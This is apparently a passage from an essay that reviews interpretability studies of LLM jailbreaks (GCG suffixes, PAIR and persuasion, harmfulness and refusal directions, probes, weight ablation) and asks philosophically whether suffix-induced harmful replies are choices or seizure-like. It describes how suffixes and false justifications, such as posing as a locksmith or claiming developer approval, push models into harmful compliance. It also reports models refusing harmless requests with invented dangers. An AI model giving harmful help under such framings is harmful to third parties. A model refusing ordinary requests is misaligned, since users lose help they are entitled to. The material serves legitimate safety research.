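In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found more overlap between the mechanisms of different jailbreaks than the different patterns left by DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack in the same model would suggest. They tested 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, on 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activation at the last instruction token.

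The vectors for different attack types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. The team then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed successful prompts of other types. Subtracting the vector from GCG's gibberish stopped every attack they tried on Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, though most of those attacks used readable prompts. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, 57% to 66% of the attacks still worked.

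Subtracting the vector of a readable jailbreak also worked against GCG suffixes. In one example, the model had complied with a request about smuggling when a GCG suffix was added. With the vector subtracted, it refused and explained that smuggling is illegal.

The team then measured how similar the model's activation at the end of the instruction was to a harmfulness direction. On Vicuna 13B, every successful type of jailbreak, including GCG, lowered this similarity. Most other models showed the same effect, though it was much weaker in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked.

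Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested how much of the common effect depended on harmfulness by removing the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeating the subtraction. The table shows how many previously successful attacks still worked.

| Model | After subtracting the full vector | After subtracting it without the harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
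| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Removing the harmfulness component made the vectors much less effective at stopping attacks in four of these five models, all except MPT 7B. The team concludes that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of how jailbreaks work, but not the only part.

This is the best evidence against a sharp contrast between suffixes and persuasion. If both weaken the model's representation of harm, it is harder to claim that persuasion changes the model's view of a request while a suffix only disables its response.

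The shared mechanism may lie at a late stage, though. Every jailbreak vector leads from prompts the model refuses to versions it often answers. We would therefore expect the vectors to be similar near the stage that determines whether the model refuses, even if the attacks affect that stage in different ways. Subtracting any of them would then make the model more likely to refuse.

The harmfulness direction in this study also may not represent harm alone. The team measured it in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separated only later. If Vicuna is organised the same way, part of the apparent drop in harmfulness could be a drop in refusal. To check the direction, the team showed that adding it made models refuse harmless requests, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either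 direction has this effect.

Measuring at the last instruction token raises another problem for GCG. That token is gibberish, while the harmfulness direction comes from the ends of ordinary sentences, so any nonsense might lower the similarity. Arditi and colleagues dealt with this problem for the refusal direction by testing random strings of the same length, and the same control would help here.

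The subtraction was also a fairly heavy edit. It lowered the Qwen model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam by 16 percentage points, and Qwen was the model in which the vectors stopped attacks most reliably.

### Does the model know?

Researchers often describe these results in terms of what the model knows or believes. Zhao and colleagues write about its "internal belief of harmfulness", and Chua and colleagues say that the model knows what it is producing. Mishra and colleagues tested how well the measurements support such claims, using 15 open models from four developers and 38 methods of reading harm from activations, which they call readers.

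They first checked whether the separation between harm and refusal was real. They looked at prompts on which two models disagreed, with one refusing and the other answering. A reader that tracks only the prompt can't follow the behaviour of both models, because they did opposite things. For models A and B, the test computes

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the chance that the reader for model A gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered, and π(B) is the same for B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both readers give the same scores and that these match A's refusals 70% of the time. They must then match B's 30% of the time, so Π is 0. If each reader instead matches its own model's refusals 70% of the time, Π is 0.4.

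For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. Π was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, a direct measure of how likely it is to refuse. The harm reading at the last instruction token is therefore largely independent of each model's decision about whether to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues claimed. This evidence doesn't depend on running the models without their template tokens.

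The second test was whether the harm reading contains anything that isn't plain from the wording. Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. They compared the readers with simple text classifiers that don't use the model's activations. One only counts words and pairs of words. Another uses a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a small separate network computes to summarise a sentence.

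| Trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples | Ranking score | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| The model's own refusals, for comparison | – | 32.1% |

The ranking score is the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To make the last column a fair comparison, the team set each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The word counter ranked prompts better than Latent Guard did. The linear probe did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifier and the model's own refusals.

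Latent Guard caught 43.9% at the last template token, but it was mostly detecting that the model was about to refuse. Much of its apparent gain came from replies that the automatic scoring wrongly counted as answers. Of 135 replies checked, only 13 gave harmful help.

The Latent Guard reading can be superficial. When a user asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay, Llama-3-8B answered normally, but the reading at the last instruction token flagged this harmless request as harmful, presumably because of the word "murder".

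Mishra and colleagues also reproduced the result that the harm signal appears to survive a jailbreak. They set a probe's threshold using ordinary, clearly worded prompts and then applied it to reworded ones. The probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. The 79% figure is therefore weaker evidence that the harm signal survives, because the probe also flags many harmless requests with similar wording.

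Their results also help to explain the large gap that Zhao and colleagues reported between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 on persuasion. Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasive harmful prompts above harmless ones, and did this better than Latent Guard, but it scored most of the persuasive harmful prompts below its threshold for a warning. It flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged. The gap therefore partly reflects where each detector's threshold was set.

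The activations had one clear advantage, which was on requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. On these, the linear probe ranked prompts better than the sentence-embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 on the ranking scale, though it needed thousands of labelled examples. Models seem to carry some information about harm that remains when a request is framed persuasively and that the sentence embedding misses.

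These findings weaken the claim that a jailbroken model knows the request is harmful, at least when the only evidence is a high reading at the last instruction token. A word counter can produce a similar reading without knowing anything about harm. But the findings don't show that models lack such knowledge. Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple readers at two tokens, so they could have missed a judgment spread over many tokens. Their test set also contained no suffixes found with gradients.

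What models can do with the information is better evidence of knowledge. In the reply-inversion test, the harmfulness direction controlled the answer to a question about harm, which a trace of alarming words would not obviously do. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) add evidence from the model's weights. They looked for weights that mattered for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero.

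Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though they tended to refuse even these tasks until the researchers supplied the start of an answer. The researchers could also impair refusal without impairing harmful writing, and the reverse.

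Writing harmful content and understanding why it is harmful therefore depend on partly separate weights, so a model could keep its understanding of harm while a suffix makes it write a harmful answer. But Orgad and colleagues tested what models could do when asked, not what happens inside them during an attack. A model that can explain why an answer is harmful may not be using that understanding when it writes one.

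### Disowning the reply

People often disown what they did during a seizure. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, studied whether language models can notice and report their own internal states. One of its experiments tested something comparable by inserting an unrelated word, "bread", as the model's reply. The model's next reply described the word as an accident.

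The researchers then repeated the test, this time adding a direction representing "bread" to the activations before the inserted reply. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model now accepted the word as something it had meant to say. The text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but this kind of introspection was unreliable in the models of the time.

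*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a related study from the UK's AI Security Institute by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, examines whether frontier models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages. If they can, many safety tests that supply the start of a reply may be less realistic than researchers assume.

There appears to be no published test of this kind on replies produced by an adversarial suffix. Unlike the inserted "bread", every word of such a reply is generated by the model, and its activations before the reply already made the agreeable opening likely. If the model decides whether it meant a reply by checking those activations, it may well accept the harmful answer as its own. That acceptance would prove little, since researchers in the "bread" experiment produced the same acceptance by editing the activations.

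A useful version of the test would compare three harmful replies to the same request: one obtained with a suffix, one obtained by persuasion and one that the researchers inserted. Researchers would then ask the model whether it had meant to give each reply. Models learn to disapprove of harmful content, so the model might apologise for all three, and only a difference between its answers would be informative. The suffix would still be in the conversation when the model answered, so researchers would have to block attention to it, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did. Otherwise, the suffix might affect the model's account of the reply as well as the reply itself.

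## Arguments for and against calling the output a seizure

Whether a model accepted a harmful reply as its own or disowned it wouldn't settle whether it had chosen the reply. Kingston disowned an assault that the courts treated as intentional. Philosophers of action look instead at how an act comes about. Their main theories concern people, and applying them to adversarial suffixes extends them in ways those philosophers did not.

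### Acting for a reason

A man comes home and switches on the light, which alerts a burglar. He switches on the light intentionally but doesn't intentionally alert the burglar. Speaks (2004) uses this example in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* to explain a theory by the philosopher Donald Davidson. The man wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Davidson called a want paired with a belief in this way a reason, and held that someone acts for a reason only if that reason causes the act.

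The causal condition matters because people often have reasons that play no part in what they do. A woman may want exercise and know that walking to work provides it, but walk only because her car has broken down.

A reason can also cause a movement without the person acting on it. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, though he never chooses to let go.

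Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A reason has to cause an act "in the right way", and Davidson thought it hopeless to spell out what that means. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends Davidson on this point and adds that the climber performs no action at all, unlike a gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired on purpose, though he didn't intend the stampede.

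### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask how the process behind an act would have responded to different reasons. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer describes a driver who steers to the right on purpose. The driver has what Fischer calls guidance control, which he would lack if a sneeze or an epileptic seizure had made the car go right. He has this control even if, unknown to him, the steering is broken and the car would have gone right whatever he did. On this view, a model's reply could be a choice even though its weights and prompt fix the probability of every token.

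*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives two conditions for guidance control. The act must come from the agent's own "mechanism", meaning the way the act came about, and the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. To test this responsiveness, we keep the kind of mechanism fixed and imagine other situations.

- *Receptivity:* there are situations in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and these form an understandable pattern.
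- *Reactivity:* in at least one of them, the agent would act differently for that reason.

Suppose you pay $50 for a concert ticket, but you would recognise $5 million as too high a price and not $6 million. Fischer and Ravizza would doubt that you were responsible for the purchase, because your pattern of recognition makes no sense.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own because a hypnotist, or someone who secretly stimulated a person's brain, might leave the person responsive to reasons. Fischer thinks people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for the actions it produces, which requires them to have certain beliefs about themselves as agents.

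### Disowned desires and automatic acts

Harry Frankfurt puts more weight on what people want their own desires to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view through two drug addicts who can't resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes this desire didn't move her, while the willing addict is content that it does. Frankfurt holds that only the willing addict takes the drug of her own free will.

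Notes from Pomona College describe a third character, Frankfurt's wanton, who has no preference about which of his desires should move him. So he can't be an unwilling addict, but his will isn't free either.

The main difficulty for Frankfurt's test is that someone could manipulate the higher preference too. A drug might make an addict glad to be addicted, and she would then be acting freely according to the test. A suffix that made a model both answer a request and approve of its answer would raise the same problem.

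Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, ask why the law excuses Parks, the sleepwalker, when we still blame people for many things they do without thinking. In one of their examples, a man sees a stranger drop a $50 note and pockets it before he has time to consider what to do, yet he still seems to deserve blame.

They distinguish automatic acts from automatisms by what happens when something interrupts the act. A driver on a familiar road steers automatically but takes conscious control again when conditions change. When something blocks a sleepwalker's action, he becomes confused and does not regain conscious control. An automatic act therefore remains under a kind of indirect supervision that an automatism lacks.

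Levy and Bayne also separate global automatisms, such as sleepwalking, from local ones, such as anarchic hand syndrome. People with this syndrome are fully conscious, but one hand reaches for a cup or opens a door without the person directing it. Some patients have to hold it down with the other hand.

### The seizure argument

None of these philosophers defends a seizure argument about language models, but their theories supply the parts for one:

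1. A reply is a choice only if it comes from a capacity to weigh reasons for and against giving it.
2. An adversarial suffix disables that capacity for the request in question and gives the model no reason to answer.
3. Persuasion leaves the capacity working and gives it reasons, even if they are bad ones.
4. A model therefore doesn't choose to answer under a suffix, but does choose to answer when someone persuades it.

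The experiments give this some support. Changing a few characters usually disables a suffix, and blocking attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens usually restores refusal. Misspelling weakens persuasive prompts much less than it weakens suffixes, but these prompts lose much of their effect when their claims are changed.

The argument has two gaps even if its evidence is sound. It assumes that the model could weigh reasons in the first place. It also shows at most that the reply isn't a choice, which doesn't mean that it resembles a seizure. Davidson's climber, for example, let go without choosing to but wasn't having a seizure.

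The claim that a suffix gives the model no reason to comply is also weaker than it seems. Developers train chat models to help, so the request already favours answering, and a suffix could work just by removing the model's reason to refuse. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the suffix disables the model's capacity to weigh the harm.

### The competence of the answer

The obvious objection to calling the output a seizure is that a model given an adversarial suffix can produce organised instructions that fit the request. A person having a convulsion can't explain how to pick a lock. Kingston's account of lowered restraint seems to fit better.

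A defender of the argument can reply that being able to carry out a task is different from being able to decide whether to do it. Dr Z and Parks both seem to have had the first ability without the second, and Levy and Bayne accept that people in global automatisms perform fairly complex actions.

They also describe those people as acting in a robotic way, with little awareness of their surroundings. That doesn't fit a model that picks up the details of a request and responds to them. Anarchic hand syndrome is closer, because one kind of behaviour escapes control while everything else works normally. But the patient knows the hand is moving against their intentions and can try to restrain it. A model with shallow safety alignment has learned little that would make it stop once it has begun to comply.

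On this evidence, I would reject the comparison to a convulsion but keep two others, lost restraint and local automatism. Someone who has only lost some restraint should still respond to a strong enough reason to stop, whereas reasoning can't stop a local automatism such as an anarchic hand.

### The mechanism behind persuasion

Persuasion also works by changing a model's activations. Yu and colleagues found that PAIR's persuasive prompts and GCG's suffixes both moved activations away from the refusal direction. If being able to trace a suffix's effect through the network means that the model had no choice, then the same is true of persuasion.

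Keil's discussion of deviant chains explains why looking more closely at the network won't remove this problem. Nature, he writes, "draws no distinction between normal and deviant causal chains". He compares them to the effects of a medicine, where an effect is a side effect because nobody wanted it, and chemists can't find that property in the molecule. Similarly, the numbers in an activation won't be marked as reasoning or as interference.

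Whether the output is more like a seizure or a choice must depend on whether the content of the added text causes it. Meincke and colleagues came close to testing this. They found that claiming a famous AI developer's approval raised compliance sharply, although most of the prompt's wording stayed the same.

But the content of a thought or prompt can affect what happens without serving as a reason. The climber's grip loosened because of what he was thinking about, and a thought about lunch wouldn't have had that effect. A famous name might make agreement more probable without the model evaluating whether fame justifies the answer. This weakens the claim that persuasion gives the model reasons. A defender of that claim would have to show that the persuasion stops working when the model is given evidence that the reason is false or irrelevant.

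### Inputs and interventions

Fischer treats direct electronic stimulation of the brain as a different mechanism from ordinary practical reasoning. He relies on our intuitions about clear cases, and an adversarial suffix isn't a clear case. A person takes in an argument by hearing or reading it, while a drug bypasses understanding. But a model receives both arguments and gibberish as tokens and processes them with the same weights.

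We can therefore apply the theory in two ways. If the suffix counts as part of the mechanism, we keep it in place and ask whether the model would respond to other reasons. If it counts as part of the circumstances, we can remove it, and the model then refuses. In that case the mechanism looks responsive, and the prompt with the suffix is merely a case in which it fails.

Todd and Tognazzini show what is wrong with the more lenient reading by inventing Tony, who can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them but can't see this about yours. He slaps you to amuse a friend. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions appear to make him responsible because he recognises so many other reasons, even though he couldn't have recognised the one that mattered. If Fischer and Ravizza say his pattern of recognition is too odd to qualify, they also have to excuse him for slapping anyone else.

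A model under a suffix resembles Tony if it can detect harm in other prompts but not in this one. Todd and Tognazzini suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. I think this is also the right standard for suffix attacks, but the evidence on whether a model meets it is mixed. The harm stays represented at the tokens of the request, which the suffix can't affect, but the template tokens take in less of that information. The model may therefore contain the information without being able to use it as a reason.

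### Suffixes that carry meaning

Some suffixes may have meaning for the model, even though people can't read them. Scherbakov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes shifted Qwen3-8B towards accepting hypothetical framings, and Duan and colleagues showed that models can extract facts from text that looks like noise. If a suffix works as a fictional pretext, it belongs with the semantic jailbreaks, and the seizure argument fails for it.

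The defender can concede those cases and point out that meaning isn't enough to make the output a choice. An instruction to begin with "Sure" has a meaning, but it gives no reason to think the harmful answer is acceptable. A hypnotic suggestion also has a meaning, and both Fischer and the *Model Penal Code* treat hypnosis as undermining a person's control.

This reply works for a suffix that acts as a bare instruction to agree, but less well for one that acts as a pretext. If the suffix led the model to treat the request as part of a novel, the model would have something to weigh, and its output would resemble an honest mistake. Researchers would therefore have to classify suffixes one at a time, and their current concept labels aren't specific enough for that.

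### Refusal as a reflex

The argument is even weaker if refusal was never a choice. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that safety training reinforces shallow dispositions without giving models a capacity to deliberate about norms. His main evidence is prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness. In one, a sad student with nobody to practise with asks the model to argue for a repugnant position in a mock debate. Even if the story were true, the model would have to weigh the student's needs against the harm of writing hate speech. Millière thinks it instead follows whichever disposition the framing activates more strongly.

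Millière rejects the objection that the model just fails to see through the trick. He argues that models understand such situations but fail to weigh what they know. Asked directly whether a grandmother would recite a recipe for napalm as a bedtime story, they can say that this is unusual. People also respond to moral conflicts quickly and intuitively, but they can notice a conflict and override their first response by thinking it through.

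Millière doesn't discuss optimised suffixes as a type of jailbreak, but his view applies to them. If refusal is a trained reflex, a suffix suppresses it much as an anaesthetic suppresses a knee jerk, and the model loses a reflex rather than a capacity for choice. Output obtained by persuasion would not be a choice either, because persuasion would also work by triggering one disposition against another.

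Good evidence supports Millière. Models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence. Many also refuse to say where to shoot a good photo, a senseless pattern of the kind that Fischer and Ravizza's ticket example excludes. When researchers edited Gemma to make it refuse a question about yoga, it gave a made-up danger as the reason. That looks more like a seizure than most suffix attacks do, because the edit produced inappropriate behaviour instead of removing a restraint.

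Levy and Bayne's work offers a partial reply. Automatic acts can still belong to the person who performs them, as long as that person would take control if something went wrong. A trained refusal could likewise belong to the model if the model could notice a conflict and reconsider. Qi and colleagues took a small step toward this by training Llama 2 to break off partway through harmful answers. It is unclear whether the model learned to reconsider or only acquired a second reflex.

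Millière says that reasoning models haven't solved the problem, and persuasion still worked on several of them in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 experiment. But a model that writes out the considerations before it answers has a chance to weigh them. The reflex objection is strong for the small models used in most suffix experiments, but weaker for a reasoning model whose refusals change sensibly as the facts change.

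### One request and three questions

Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, and the model refuses. In a second conversation the user adds a suffix, and the model answers. In a third, the user drops the suffix and falsely claims to be a locksmith hired by the neighbour, and the model answers again.

A researcher could compare the two answers by rewording the added text, rebutting the reason given in it, or making the harm more serious, and checking whether each answer changes. The entries in this table are predictions from the seizure argument, not results.

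| Change to the prompt | Predicted effect with the suffix | Predicted effect with the false justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the added text | The model refuses | The model usually still answers |
| State that the neighbour has hired nobody | Little effect beyond that of any extra sentence | The model refuses |
| State that the user plans to hurt the neighbour | The model still answers | The model refuses more often |

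Existing experiments bear mainly on the first row. Suffixes usually stop working after small edits, while persuasive prompts often still work when paraphrased. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody knows how to reword a suffix while keeping whatever meaning it has for the model.

The second row needs a control. Any extra sentence might break a fragile suffix, and a careless researcher could mistake this for a response to the rebuttal. The remedy is to put a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place and calculate

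response to the rebuttal = P(answer | neutral sentence) − P(answer | rebuttal)

Suppose the model answers 60% of the time when the locksmith story comes with a neutral sentence and 15% of the time when it comes with the rebuttal. Suppose the rates with the suffix are 40% and 38%. The rebuttal would then lower the answer rate by 45 percentage points for the story but only 2 for the suffix, which would support the seizure argument. If the model kept answering after the rebuttal in both cases, the locksmith story would look more like a trigger than a reason.

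The third row helps distinguish an automatism from lost restraint. A disinhibited person might help someone break into a house but refuse to help with an assault. If a model under a suffix also helped with less serious harms but refused more serious ones, some of its capacity to weigh harm would have survived.

But the model may refuse in that case simply because a more alarming request needs a stronger push away from refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes worked less often on requests that already lay far along the refusal direction, especially in Vicuna.

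Researchers could reduce this problem by changing the facts and keeping the alarming words the same. One prompt might say that the neighbour is at home and does not know the user is coming, and another that she is away and does know. Neither version mentions violence, so a model would have to infer which is more dangerous. If its answers reflected that difference across many examples with the suffix present, I would take this as good evidence that the suffix had weakened its restraint without disabling its judgment.

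### Whether a model is an agent

The output might be neither a seizure nor a choice, because the model might not be an agent. A seizure interrupts someone's agency, so a system without agency can't have a seizure or make a choice. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that people answer questions because they want to help and believe that their words convey what the other person wants to know. Philosophers call an act done for reasons an intentional action. Whether a model's replies qualify depends on whether it has anything like those wants and beliefs.

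*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models lack the intentions needed to give their words literal meaning. On this view, a burglar can still learn something from a harmful reply, but the model hasn't told the burglar anything. If this is right, it would be hard to say that a model had been persuaded, and the contrast between persuasion and a suffix attack would be much less useful.

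Others explain what models can do by attributing mental states to them. Dung and Thormann (2026) call these people inflationists. Some inflationists attribute only internal representations, while others add beliefs and desires, full intentional agency or even consciousness. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

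*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that models have a limited form of agency. It relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Its evidence is that models can use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if they have such states than if they only pass on what people have written. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a related view, that beliefs, like tectonic plates, are real because the best theory of the data includes them.

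An interpretationist can make the seizure argument clearer. We might say the locksmith story worked because the model wanted to help and believed the user had permission. To explain why it answered under a suffix, we would have to cite a particular string of tokens, and attributing a new belief to the model would add nothing. But we would still need beliefs and desires to explain why the answer was about doors and why its steps came in a sensible order. The model would then be an agent in writing the answer but not in switching from refusing to answering. This is my extension of the theory, and it fits the combination of fragile suffixes and competent answers better than the view that the whole system had a seizure.

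Murray Shanahan and colleagues have suggested describing a chatbot as a model playing a character. On this view, the refusals belong to the assistant character, and a suffix might either impair that character or cause the model to play another one that never had any scruples. In the second case, the output is neither a seizure nor a change of mind, because the character that refused is no longer there, which isn't true of any of the medical or legal cases.

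Agency might also not be enough for responsibility. In a 2014 book, Levy argued for the consciousness thesis, which The Philosophers' Magazine's review, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, summarises as the claim that responsible agents must be conscious of the facts that make their acts morally significant. A model without consciousness would not meet this condition even if it weighed reasons perfectly. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, argue instead that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it.

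These disputes matter more for whether anyone can blame a model than for whether a suffix affects it differently from a false justification. Researchers can ask the three questions even if the system has no inner life. They would then be testing which inputs change the output, and "choice" would be shorthand for a particular kind of sensitivity to input.

### What the output says about a model's values

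Levy and Bayne suggest treating out-of-character behaviour as a sign that the person lacked control. Parks had no history of violence and got on well with his parents-in-law, so his attack on them pointed to a failure of control more than to hidden hatred. Similarly, if a model reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon but complies when someone adds a gibberish suffix, its answer may be evidence of a failure of control more than of bad values.

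The opposite interpretation is that the suffix removes a polite surface and reveals what the model is really like. Levy and Bayne take this idea seriously for people. In their example, Janice is walking down a dark alley when she hears a cry for help and runs towards it without thinking. She might say that she wasn't herself, but she could be wrong, because an unreflective act can reveal someone's character better than their own opinion of it.

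It isn't clear, though, what the suffix would reveal about a model. A detailed harmful answer could come from general training to carry out requests, without any preference for harm. Such an answer is better evidence of the model's knowledge and abilities than of its preferences.

We can also ask how much more likely the answer would be from a model with bad values:

odds of bad values afterwards = odds before × P(answer | bad values) / P(answer | good values)

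Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds a working suffix for 50% of requests on a badly disposed model and 40% on a well disposed one. If we start with even odds on which model we have, finding a suffix for a request moves them only to 5 to 4 in favor of the badly disposed one. If a flimsy excuse worked on 50% of requests in the first model and 10% in the second, its success would move the odds to 5 to 1. A successful search is weaker evidence about a model's values than an ordinary lapse because the search specifically targets inputs on which the model fails.

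The source of the influence matters too. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom discusses two cases in which other people determine what a man called Plum does. In one, they manipulate him directly when he acts. In the other, they design him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. Fischer holds that only the direct manipulation rules out responsibility, because the mechanism that produces Plum's action is not his own. Training resembles the initial design, and a suffix resembles the direct manipulation. On Fischer's view, then, a trained disposition could belong to a model even though its developers put it there, while the effect of a suffix would not. But Fischer also requires an agent to take responsibility for the mechanism, and it is unclear how a model could do that.

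Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that Frankfurt's two addicts both lack control but differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are. Similarly, a model's loss of control under a suffix may not show that the harmful output is contrary to its values. A model that also approved of such answers when no suffix was present would resemble the willing addict, and that approval would be stronger evidence against it than its answer under attack. If the model has no stable preferences about its own dispositions, it is closer to Frankfurt's wanton, and its refusals and harmful answers are equally weak evidence of its values.

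### Attacker, developer and deployer

Most of the responsibility falls on the attacker whether the output is called a seizure or a choice. Someone who adds a suffix or lies about being a locksmith intends to get the harmful answer. The lie is no less serious because the model weighed it, just as a fraudster isn't excused because the victim decided to pay. The suffix is stronger evidence of bad intent, though. An honest locksmith might write the same justification, so that prompt alone can't prove that the sender is lying, but an optimised suffix attached to a harmful request has hardly any innocent use outside research and testing.

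Levy and Bayne's discussion of habits is about individuals, but it suggests how to think about the developer. Someone who recklessly acquires a dangerous reflex can be responsible for the harm it causes, even if they couldn't stop it at the time, because they could have acted differently earlier. The ruling that prosecutors could charge Decina rested on similar reasoning. A developer is in a comparable position if it trains a model to refuse with a few stock words and knows how easily a suffix can remove them. It is at fault for releasing the model without reasonable precautions, whether or not the model had any control when it answered.

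This extension has limits, because Levy and Bayne don't think earlier choices explain all responsibility for automatic acts, and the developer isn't the one who has the reflex. A successful attack doesn't always show negligence, since no known training method stops every attack. I would give the most weight to what the developer knew, what precautions were available, and how much harm the model could help someone do.

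A deployer, such as a company that builds a customer service assistant on someone else's model, controls other precautions. It decides who can use the system, whether to screen prompts and replies, and what the model can do besides write text. The type of attack matters here because a simple perplexity filter can catch gibberish suffixes but not fluent jailbreaks. A deployer that ignored this easy defence would have a poor excuse if an ordinary gibberish suffix got through, but a better one if the attacker had told a plausible lie that a careful human employee might also have believed.
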